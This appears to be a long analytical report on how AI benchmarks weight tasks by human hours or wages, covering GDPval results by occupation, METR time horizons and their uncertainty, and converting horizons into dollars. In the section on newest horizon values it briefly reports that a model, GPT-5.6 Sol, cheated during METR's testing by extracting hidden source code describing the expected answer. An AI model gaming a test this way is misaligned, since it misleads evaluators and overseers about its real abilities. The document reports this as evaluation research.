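If T is 20%, a failed task contributes 0.2² = 0.04 times its squared weight, and a completed task contributes 0.8² = 0.64 times its squared weight. Kish's formula in effect uses 0.16 for both, so it overstates the uncertainty for a system that fails all the heaviest tasks and understates it for one that completes them. Even in the first case, the extra precision is unreliable, because a single success on the 605-hour task would add 5.3 points to the score.

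### Errors in hours and errors in wages

With imputed prices, an error in a task's hours changes its weight in both scores. If the 605-hour task really takes 300 hours, its share of the hours falls from 5.3% to 2.7%, its share of the dollars from 6.2% to 3.2%, and the effective sample size by hours rises from 144 to about 196. Random errors in the estimated hours also tend to make the weights look more uneven than they are.

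Lu and colleagues show how large such errors can be. They had a language model estimate the hours, then asked practitioners to correct the estimates. The practitioners multiplied them by factors ranging from 0.33 for procurement to 1.54 for part of the healthcare work. For software engineering they cut 2,458 hours to 946, mainly because developers could reuse code from one task in another. The 11 software tasks now hold 39% of all the hours, but would hold 63% if the practitioners had corrected only the other fields. Lu and colleagues also tried raising every estimate by 20%, which raises the total value by 20% but leaves each task's share unchanged.

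An error in wages affects only the dollar values. When Zeinali and colleagues replaced median wages with mean wages, the average value of GLM 5.2's output per GDPval task rose from $74.19 to $85.57, while the time saved stayed the same. As with hours, an error that raises all wages by the same percentage cancels out of a wage-weighted score. But if the wage for one occupation is 20% too low, all of that occupation's tasks get too little weight, and adding more tasks from the same occupation won't average out the error. Errors in individual hour estimates do partly average out, unless they fall on a giant task.

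### Remedies and their costs

**Resampling the tasks** gives an interval based on the actual results, without Kish's assumption. Each draw needs its own total hours as well as its own hours earned, because both change with the tasks drawn. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, puts random weights on the tasks instead of drawing them at random. To compare two conditions, it applies the same weights to both.

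The interval should come from resampling whole tasks, not single attempts or gradings. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.48, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks can't replace this resampling. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports run-to-run intervals separately from its main ones because they capture only the variation in an agent's behavior. Lu and colleagues' interval of 1.8 points either way for their best agent comes from three runs on the same tasks, so it doesn't show how much the score would change with other tasks.

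A single run can still change the score a lot when one task has a large weight. Zeinali and colleagues compared two outputs from GLM 5.2 for each of the 220 GDPval tasks, and the verdict changed on 49. A change on the 100-hour task would move the time-weighted score by 4.8 points. Running and grading the most heavily weighted tasks more often would reduce this noise, but experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study took over an hour per comparison on average.

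Resampling takes little computation once the results for each task are available, but it can't make up for missing long tasks. About 37% of draws leave out the largest task and about 26% include it more than once, so the interval can be wide. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune machine-learning models, resamples within each research category to keep the mix constant. It still finds considerable uncertainty for methods whose gains come from a few tasks. Resampling within duration bands would be riskier. If the 605-hour task had a band to itself, every draw would include it exactly once, and the interval would leave out the uncertainty that task causes.

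**Capping the weights** limits how much any one task can count. With a cap of 100 hours, the effective sample size of GDPval's full set would rise from 144 to at least 216. But the score would no longer be a share of human hours, and it would usually be higher for a system that fails long tasks. In the toy set, capping the spreadsheet at 4 hours raises the score of the system that completes only the contract review from 15% by hours to 2 out of 7, or 29%. For a wage-weighted score, it also matters whether the cap applies to hours or to prices, because a cap on prices mostly reduces the weight of well-paid work. It makes sense to set the cap before seeing the results and to publish the uncapped score as well.

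**Reporting by duration band** avoids the choice of weights. Readers can see where success drops off and combine the bands in whatever proportions suit them, but the long bands may contain very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on METR's time horizons, points out that only 14 tasks in METR's data took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed none of the six tasks between two and four hours, but a system with a true success rate of 30% would fail all six about 12% of the time. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper replied that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons people misread the results. METR doesn't weight tasks by length, so equal weights don't solve the problem when few tasks bear on a conclusion. Each band should come with its number of tasks and an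 uncertainty interval.

**Leaving out the largest task** is the quickest check, and it doesn't require the full results. If the task has a share p of the weight and the system scored s on it, the score without it is:

(T − ps) / (1 − p)

For the full GDPval set, p is 5.3% by hours. Removing the 605-hour task would change a time-weighted score of 30% to 31.7% if the system had failed the task and to 26.1% if it had completed it. If two systems change places when the task is removed, their order depended on it. Dropping the task permanently is harder to justify than removing it for this check, because long projects are real work and may be the reason for weighting by hours.

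## Comparing occupations with different hourly rates

In a wage-weighted score, the hourly rates of two occupations set an exchange rate between their hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives median hourly wages for about 830 US occupations in May 2025. Here are three of them:

| Occupation | Median hourly wage | Customer service hours with the same pay |
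|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $76.76 | 3.57 |
| Software developer | $65.38 | 3.04 |
| Customer service representative | $21.53 | 1 |

Measured by wages, an hour of legal work counts as much as 3 hours and 34 minutes of customer service, or 1 hour and 10 minutes of software development.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 hours of work from each occupation, worth $16,367 in total. An AI system that completes all the customer service work and nothing else scores 33% by hours and 13% by dollars. If it completes all the legal work instead, it still scores 33% by hours, but 47% by dollars.

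The exchange rate between occupations depends on which wage we use and which year it comes from. An hour of legal work is worth 3.6 hours of customer service at median wages but 4.0 at mean wages, which are $89.35 for lawyers and $22.40 for customer service representatives. The survey also leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, who include some of the best-paid lawyers, and it doesn't count overtime pay or the cost of benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median for lawyers at $72.67 in May 2024, the wage year that GDPval uses. Updating the wages by one year would raise the price of every legal task by 5.6% without any change in the tasks.

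### How one model's results differ by occupation

Zeinali and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of occupations in both dollars and hours. They ran GLM 5.2 once on each of the 220 public GDPval tasks and had another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compare each output with the work of an expert who didn't use AI. Net value is the imputed price of the tasks on which GLM 5.2 won or tied, minus the cost of running it on all of them. Hours saved are the expert's time minus the AI's running time, again counting only wins and ties. They sort the 44 occupations into 13 groups:

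| Occupation group | Wins or ties | Net value per task | Hours saved per task | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 69% | $205 | 3.91 | $49 |
| Computer and mathematical | 80% | $186 | 2.59 | $64 |
| Management | 79% | $135 | 2.43 | $51 |
| Production | 40% | $122 | 3.36 | $34 |
| Business and financial | 57% | $74 | 1.68 | $40 |
| Protective service | 60% | $62 | 1.11 | $50 |
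| Legal | 60% | $55 | 0.56 | $72 |
| Personal care and service | 96% | $54 | 2.87 | $17 |
| Community and social service | 60% | $53 | 1.74 | $28 |
| Arts, design and media | 46% | $47 | 1.22 | $35 |
| Healthcare | 28% | $44 | 0.74 | $53 |
| Office and administrative | 38% | $24 | 1.11 | $21 |
| Sales | 55% | $23 | 0.72 | $28 |

The last column divides the average price of the successful tasks by the hours that experts needed for them.

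Personal care and service (here, concierges and recreation workers) ranks first by win rate, third by hours and eighth by dollars. Legal work ranks last by hours and seventh by dollars. GLM 5.2 saves about five times as many hours on a personal care task as on a legal one, but the net value is almost the same because a lawyer's hour costs over four times as much.

Part of the gap in hours comes from subtracting the model's running time, not from differences in pay. Successful legal tasks took experts only 1.31 hours on average, and GLM 5.2 ran for 0.38 hours on them, which removes 29% of the hours saved. The cost of running it removes only about 3% of the dollar value. Subtracting running time counts an hour of waiting for a machine as an hour of a lawyer's work, which greatly reduces the measured saving on short tasks.

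Engineering leads in both dollars and hours, mainly because its tasks are long. Each dollar value before AI costs is the success rate times the expert hours per success times the hourly rate. For engineering this is 0.69 × 6.11 × $49, or about $207. For computer work, which consists only of software development, it is 0.80 × 3.67 × $64, or about $188. Computer work has a higher success rate and a higher hourly rate, so it would lead in dollars if its tasks were as long as engineering's.

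The leaders by dollars and hours differ once Zeinali and colleagues divide by the energy the AI used. Software development has the higher net value per megajoule ($524, against $414 for engineering), but engineering saves more hours per megajoule (7.9, against 7.3). This result depends on how the researchers divide the energy among tasks, because 20 tasks ran at the same time on shared hardware. Their main method splits the power at each moment among the tasks still running. If every task in a batch gets an equal share of the energy instead, software development leads by both measures. Engineering's lead by hours also depends on which tasks are included. When the researchers removed one random task from each group, that lead held in only 40% of trials.

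Most of the other rankings are uncertain too. Software development, legal work, production, and community and social service each consist of a single occupation with five tasks, so one wrong verdict changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Human experts agreed with the AI judge on only 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked. The contrast between legal and personal care work is better supported. Their 95% intervals for hours saved don't overlap (0.05 to 1.34 for legal work and 1.75 to 3.98 for personal care), while their intervals for net value overlap almost completely.

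The group rankings are broadly similar for the other four models that Zeinali and colleagues tested, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 for dollars and from 0.66 to 0.91 for hours. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all five models were tested on the same tasks, whose lengths and wages alone would make the rankings similar.

The win rate doesn't seem to rise or fall with pay. It averages 62% for both the four best-paid and the four worst-paid groups in the table. The covariance formula therefore suggests that weighting by wages wouldn't change GLM 5.2's overall score much, even though it greatly changes the order of the occupations.

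The choice of human baseline has a larger effect. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI, the model's net value per megajoule fell by 70% and its hours saved per megajoule fell by 65%.

### Win rates by occupation in GDPval

GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert on all five tasks in each of four occupations: administrative services managers, medical and health services managers, recreation workers, and securities and financial services sales agents. It did so on only one of five tasks for registered nurses, order clerks, producers and directors, and two types of supervisor. For the three occupations in the wage example, it matched or beat the expert on three of five tasks for lawyers, four for software developers and two for customer service representatives. If it completed the same share of each occupation's hours in that 300-hour example, it would score 60%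 by hours and 65% by dollars.

Patwardhan and colleagues used human graders for their own tests in 2025 and found that every model did badly in some occupations, while several came close to the experts in others. According to Transformer's news report on the results, *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat the human software developers, and Claude also at least matched the editors. Claude did especially well in the government, retail and wholesale sectors. Models did less well in many occupations that depend on building relationships, working out what a client wants or making judgment calls.

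These 2025 results are too old to show which occupations are still hard for AI. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the 2025 models with 47.6% wins or ties, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so at that overall rate GPT-5.5 can be below 50% in at most 13 of the 44 occupations.

### Counting wages only once

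Occupations also differ in how many people they employ, so an estimate for the whole economy has to weight them. Weighting them by their wage bill counts wages twice if tasks are already measured by price.

GDPval's finance sector includes both customer service representatives and financial managers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 2,595,750 of the former, with a median wage of $21.53, and 841,710 of the latter, with a median of $80.08. Suppose every task takes one hour. The table shows how much of the total score each occupation controls under three sets of weights:

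| What the weights include | Customer service representatives | Financial managers |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Employment × wage | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Employment × wage × wage | 18.2% | 81.8% |

The middle row gives the correct weights for a wage-weighted score, because each occupation's weight is its share of the combined wage bill. The last row multiplies the wage bill by task prices, which counts wages twice. A system that does all the customer service work and none of the managers' work would then score 18% instead of 45%. A financial manager counts as much as 3.7 customer service representatives when wages are counted once, and 13.8 when they are counted twice.

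Zeinali and colleagues avoid double counting wages within each sector by weighting occupations by employment. Some double counting can remain between sectors, however, because they weight each sector by its share of GDP, and a large part of a sector's GDP is its payroll. Suppose two sectors employ equally many people, one pays $60 an hour and the other $20, and their GDP is proportional to their pay. The GDP weights are then 75% and 25%. If each sector's tasks take one hour and are priced at its own wage, the better-paid sector accounts for 90% of the total value, although it has 75% of the wage bill.

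The GDP weights also give individual workers very unequal influence. The arts, design and media group has a weight of 7.1% and about 380,000 workers, while office and administrative work has 13.9% and about 6 million. Each arts, design and media worker therefore counts about eight times as much as each office and administrative worker. One reason is that the information sector's GDP includes telecommunications and software companies, but GDPval represents the sector with producers, editors, journalists and technicians.

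Employment weights create a further problem because they multiply the number of workers by the average value of a sampled task. This gives an occupation with long tasks extra influence, even if its members work no more hours a year than anyone else. Successful production tasks took experts 9.04 hours on average, so they are worth an average of $310 each, compared with $95 for successful legal tasks, even though lawyers earn about twice as much an hour as production workers.

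For an estimate of how much payroll goes to work that AI can do, it is better to calculate the time-weighted score T within each occupation and then weight it by the occupation's wage bill B:

payroll-weighted score = ΣBT / ΣB

Here Σ is a sum over occupations. Wages affect the result only through B, and the length of the sampled tasks cancels within each occupation. The result still depends on the sampled tasks resembling the rest of each occupation's work, which is a strong assumption with five tasks per occupation.

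### Prices from different labor markets

Market prices are also difficult to use because a client's bill covers more than the worker's wage. Brand and Burnham compare 29-hour freelance projects, which paid about $21 an hour, with two-hour legal tasks. A corporate lawyer would have to charge $300 an hour to match the average freelance fee of $600 in two hours. That rate is plausible for an experienced lawyer, but it is about four times the median wage for lawyers.

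At the median wage, the same two hours cost $154. The freelance project is about 15 times as large as the legal task in hours, four times as large if we price the legal task at the lawyer's wage, and about equal if we use a $300 billing rate. The billing rate also pays for the firm's offices, support staff and profits. A benchmark that used market prices for freelancers and prices imputed from wages for lawyers would make the legal work look cheaper just because the pricing methods differ.

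Market prices don't always follow hours, even within one marketplace. The most expensive of the ten public freelance projects, a set of interior design renderings for an apartment, took 22 hours, while the earbud animations took 60 hours and cost less.

Hourly rates differ more between countries. The average pay in OmegaUse-OfficeVal is $2.95 an hour. In the full GDPval set, the average price divided by the average hours gives $45.36 an hour, about 15 times as much.

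The difference in country explains only part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues chose work for junior staff, while GDPval includes lawyers, engineers and managers. A fairer US comparison is the median hourly wage for secretaries and administrative assistants outside legal, medical and executive offices, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at $22.86. By that comparison, the type of job accounts for roughly a factor of two. The remaining factor of nearly eight reflects a combination of lower Chinese pay, the low prices of online outsourcing and errors in the experts' guesses. Zhou and colleagues also convert yuan to dollars at the market exchange rate (1 yuan to 14.6 cents), which doesn't adjust for the lower cost of living in China.

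Pooling OmegaUse-OfficeVal with the public part of GDPval gives 320 tasks. The Chinese office tasks from OmegaUse-OfficeVal make up 31% of the tasks, 10% of the hours and 0.8% of the dollar value. A system that failed all of them would lose less than one percentage point on a wage-weighted score. If we priced them at $22.86 an hour instead, they would make up 5.7% of the dollar value.

The right price depends on whose costs the score is meant to measure. A Chinese company deciding whether to automate the work needs the Chinese price. For comparing the abilities of AI systems, it makes little sense to count a spreadsheet eight times as much because the office is in Chicago. Using a single wage table for all the tasks avoids this problem.

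### Whether pay measures the value of an hour

The argument for weighting by dollars rests on what employers are willing to pay. A firm that pays $77 for an hour of legal work and $22 for an hour of customer service presumably expects the legal hour to bring in or save at least $77. In a competitive labor market, firms keep hiring until the last hour they buy is worth about what it costs, so relative wages reflect the relative market value of an extra hour. Weighting by hours leaves out these differences in value and the years of training that make some hours so productive.

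One objection to dollar weights is that wages depend on scarcity as well as usefulness. A bank couldn't function without customer service, but many people can do the job, so the wage is low. Defenders can reply that a small change should be valued at replacement cost. If the bank loses one hour of customer service, it can buy another for about $22.

Current wages are a less reliable guide to the value of work when AI does it, because a system that can do one hour of legal work can usually do a million. Legal work would then be less scarce and its price would fall, so multiplying a million hours by today's rate of $76.76 an hour would overstate their value. A wage-weighted score is better as a measure of what the work costs now than as a forecast of what AI will add to the economy.

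Licensing limits who can work in some occupations. In the US, practicing law generally requires a law degree, a passing score on the bar exam and a state license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If these rules keep out people who could do the job well, they raise the wage without making an hour of legal work more useful. They may also guarantee quality that clients are willing to pay for. Even then, part of the wage pays for someone who is allowed to represent the client and answer for mistakes. A wage-based measure therefore credits an AI system that drafts a good contract with the lawyer's full hourly rate, even though the system provides only some of what that rate buys.

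Bargaining power can push wages in either direction. An employer with few competitors might pay $20 for an hour that brings in $30, while a strong union might get its members more than they would earn elsewhere. The wage still shows how much payroll the employer would save by automating the hour, but it is a worse guide to how much output the economy would lose if nobody did the work. These distortions vary between occupations, so they don't cancel out in the score.

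Pay also varies by location within a country. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, registered nurses earn about $77,000 a year on average in Alabama and South Dakota, and $150,280 in California. An hour of nursing is probably not worth twice as much to patients in California. Using national medians, as GDPval does, removes this difference within an occupation. But if an occupation is concentrated in expensive cities, its national median will still be higher for that reason.

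One could also reject pay as the standard even if labor markets work well. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat the value of a benchmark item as a normative choice. They base it on a survey of 1,500 workers, who said which of their tasks they would like AI to automate and where they wanted people to stay involved. A tedious, badly paid task can then count for more than an enjoyable, well-paid one. They acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out those of consumers and many others, so these weights are no more neutral than wages.

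Their model also gives a reason not to use even the correct values directly as weights. AI companies respond to benchmarks by working on whatever raises their scores, and a noisy item makes the reward for that work riskier. For an item that is independent of the others, the best weight v is:

v = wx / (x + rs)

Here w is the item's value to society (not the wage), x is how easily effort improves it, s is the variance of its score and r is how strongly the company dislikes risk. Suppose an hour of legal work is 3.6 times as valuable as an hour of customer service, and both are equally easy to improve. If customer service scores have no noise and legal scores are noisy enough that rs equals x, the hour of legal work should get only 1.8 times the weight of the hour of customer service. Dollar weights may therefore overweight expensive work that is hard to grade reliably.

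Most of these objections concern what a dollar means, and they don't make hours a neutral measure. Weighting by hours treats every hour of work as equally important, no matter who does it. That is reasonable if we care about how much time people spend on the work, but hours are a poor measure of what the work produces.

### Hours and pay in productivity statistics

Government statisticians face the same choice when they measure how much labor an economy uses, and they publish both measures. The standard US figures for labor productivity divide output by total hours worked, so an hour of a lawyer's time counts the same as an hour of a customer service representative's. The figures for total factor productivity, which measure how efficiently the economy uses labor and capital together, adjust the hours for the composition of the workforce. They divide workers into groups by characteristics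 such as education and age, and weight the growth of each group's hours by its share of total pay:

growth in labor input = Σ(pay share × growth in hours)

The pay share is the average of the group's shares at the start and end of the period, and growth is the change in the logarithm of hours.

Suppose an economy uses 100 hours each of legal work and customer service in one year, then 110 hours of legal work and 90 of customer service in the next, at the median wages above. Total hours stay at 200. Lawyers' share of pay averages 79.7% over the two years, so pay-weighted labor input grows by 0.797 × 0.0953 − 0.203 × 0.1054, or 0.0546, a rise of 5.6%. If output also rises by 5.6%, output per hour rises by 5.6%, entirely because of the shift towards better-paid work. Output per unit of pay-weighted labor doesn't change.

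Hours measure how much working time the economy used, while pay-weighted hours measure how much productive labor that time supplied, valued at market pay. For an AI benchmark, hours measure how much of people's working time the completed tasks represent, and pay-weighted hours measure how much it would cost to hire people to do them.

This precedent shows that weighting hours by pay is a standard method, but it doesn't settle the dispute over wages, because the official measure also relies on the assumption that relative pay reflects relative productivity. The statisticians also have the advantage of weighting hours that people actually worked, so a group's influence depends on its share of the economy's pay, whereas in a benchmark it depends on which tasks the designers happened to include.

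## Stating ability as a horizon in hours or in dollars

Unlike a share of hours or dollars, a time horizon depends little on how many long or expensive tasks a benchmark contains. Suppose a system completes half of all ten-hour tasks. If the designers add ten more of these tasks and the system completes five, its credit rises by 50 hours, but its horizon stays at ten hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

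1. Give each task a human completion time t.
2. Run the AI agent on each task several times and record how often it succeeds. METR now uses six runs per task.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rates against the logarithm of t.
4. Find the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

Some tasks have a continuous score, so step 2 needs a pass mark. Kwa and colleagues set it at roughly the human level. To pass a task in RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research problems, an agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

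The curve in step 3 has the formula:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The fit finds two numbers for each agent, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

horizon at rate q = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

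If β is 0.86 (with natural logarithms), the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models they tested. With a β of 0.86, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks. Success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, and an agent can complete some tasks much longer than its horizon.

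A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

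METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date. The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope of the line.

The logarithm in step 3 treats every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth in horizons during 2023 and 2024 may have come from models moving through this easier range.

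### The newest values and their reliability

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table shows five of them, along with a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
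| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

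The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. With the January data, it is 6.5 months for 2019 to 2025, 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. On the original 170 tasks, the figure for models since 2023 was 5.4 months. Adding new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for old models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and raised those for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5), which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones.

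METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that the model fails, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just 5 of those 31 and estimated the hours for the rest. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. Some analysts exclude such models from their trends. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, excludes every model measured above 16 hours. The longer tasks in the November update should help with the shortage of failures, but their human completion times are also mostly estimates.

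When few tasks can separate the best models, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve fitting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The January figures in the table predate this correction.

Cheating can affect the measured horizon even more. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model METR had run with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and scores such attempts.

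The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If the tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the doubling time stays about the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In contrast, a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. If stronger professionals did METR's harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, which would affect the doubling time too. This possible bias remains untested.

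### How horizons differ between kinds of work

These values come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single horizon therefore can't describe performance on a benchmark that mixes the work of lawyers, nurses and film editors.

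Even within software, the trend can depend on how people estimate task lengths. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software. On these repairs the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. The hours in SWE-bench are estimates for someone who already knows the code, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that they may understate the time an outsider needs, especially on the easier repairs. The tasks would then look more spread out in length than they are for an outsider, and the horizon would seem to grow faster.

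Work that requires judgment is harder to put on this scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. The best recent designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, were rated "borderline above the bar", whereas the best designs a year earlier were clearly below it. A few such ratings show progress but don't give a horizon in hours.

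The gap between benchmarks and everyday work is also in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on their own staff's tasks. Faisal reports horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Those extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. This is good evidence that an 80% horizon of several hours on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to the jobs staff give a model.

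But the ratio probably overstates the difference in ability. Its benchmark horizons are extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured directly. The two sides may also count human hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own software they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own staff would need, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold.

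### Converting the horizon to dollars

No benchmark reports a price horizon, but it follows from the time horizon if prices depend on hours in a regular way. Suppose:

task price = k × t^b

The constant k sets the general level of prices, and b says how quickly they rise with length. An agent with a time horizon of h then has a price horizon of k × h^b. If the time horizon doubles every D months, then after D months the price horizon is:

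k × (2h)^b = 2^b × k × h^b

The price horizon has grown by a factor of 2^b, which is b doublings. It therefore doubles every D/b months. With D = 4, close to the recent values:

| b | Price of a task that is twice as long | Its hourly rate | Price horizon doubles every | Growth of the price horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 times as high | 13% lower | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| 1 | 2 times as high | the same | 4 months | 8-fold |
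| 1.25 | 2.38 times as high | 19% higher | 3.2 months | 13.5-fold |

The time horizon grows 8-fold in a year in all three rows, which means it doubles every 4 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months instead, as reported in November, the three price horizons would double every 4.5, 3.6 and 2.9 months.

If b is 1, an hour of work costs the same regardless of task length, and dollars and hours give the same rate of progress. If b is above 1, long tasks pay more per hour, perhaps because they need senior people or freelancers charge for the risk that a big project overruns. If b is below 1, long tasks pay less per hour, as when a client negotiates a discount for a large order or when the long tasks in a set come from badly paid fields. The constant k does not affect the doubling time, so prices from a cheaper country give a lower price horizon that grows just as fast.

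The same algebra applies to any change of scale, including from one kind of human hours to another. If the choice of hours explained the whole difference between 143 and 70 days on SWE-bench, the estimated times would have to rise roughly with the square of an outsider's times, because 143/70 is about 2. That seems too steep, so differences between the tasks probably matter too.

### What the published data reveal about b

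Estimating b requires a market price and a measured human completion time for each of many tasks. Most available benchmarks have only one of these: METR's tasks have times, and the Upwork jobs in UpBench have prices. GDPval has both, but it calculates its prices from hours and wages, so b is exactly 1 within each occupation. Across occupations, a regression would only show whether better-paid occupations have longer tasks.

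The Remote Labor Index is the best candidate because it has both the hours and the cost of each project. But only ten of its projects are public, which is too few to distinguish 0.8 from 1.25 when their prices are so irregular.

The summary figures for the office tasks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal put an upper limit on b. In a regression of log price on log hours, b equals the correlation r between the two, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If log price and log hours are both normally distributed, the published means and medians imply standard deviations of about 0.77 and 0.52, a ratio of 1.49. So b is 0.8 if r is 0.54, 1 if r is 0.67 and 1.25 if r is 0.84, and it can't exceed 1.49. The summary figures don't include r, so they are compatible with all three rows of the table. Anyone with the hours and prices of the individual tasks could run the regression directly, though the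 result would partly reflect how experts guessed most of the prices.

### Why scattered prices weaken the relation

The D/b rule assumes that all tasks of a given length have the same price. In practice, one 20-hour job pays $300 and another $3,000, and this variation biases the rule's results as well as adding noise.

A task may be expensive because it is long, because it is urgent, or because the client is rich. High-priced tasks are therefore typically shorter than the formula suggests. As a result, the agent's success rate falls only slowly as price rises, and a small improvement in the agent moves the 50% point far up the price scale. If price were unrelated to length, the success rate would be the same at every price and there would be no 50% point.

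The size of the effect is easy to calculate if log hours and log prices are jointly normal and the agent's success depends only on hours. At a given price, the expected log hours then change by r²/b for each unit of log price, instead of 1/b. Inverting this gives:

doubling time of the fitted price horizon = D × r² / b

Here r² is the share of the variation in log prices that log hours explain. If D is 4 months and the office tasks have a ratio of 1.49 and a correlation of 0.67, then b is about 1 and the D/b rule gives 4 months. Fitting success rates directly against prices would give 1.8 months, although the agents improve at the same speed in both cases. A price horizon may therefore appear to grow faster than the time horizon only because prices are irregular.

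Analysts can avoid this by defining the price horizon as the typical price of a task whose length equals the time horizon. The D/b rule then holds, but the price horizon only restates the time horizon in dollars and adds no information about the AI.

The calculation also fails if pay reflects differences in difficulty that hours don't. A two-hour job for a specialist might be harder for an agent than a two-hour job for an assistant, and then expensive tasks would have lower success rates than their length predicts. Fitting success against both log hours and log price would test for this. A dollar scale adds information to an hour scale only if price still predicts success after controlling for hours.

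### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed another measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon. It compares a person and an AI agent given the same budget for a task such as making a program run faster. Agents tend to progress quickly at first and then stall, while people continue to find improvements. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. It is better to use the agent for smaller budgets and hire the person for larger ones.

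METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR needed the cost of a further 1% improvement made by humans. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge read the code and discussion behind the recent records and estimated 10 hours per 1%. The judge's estimates were too low compared with the contributors' own figures, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The true cost may be higher, since the estimate excludes the research papers that inspired some of the records and most of the time people spent thinking about ideas.

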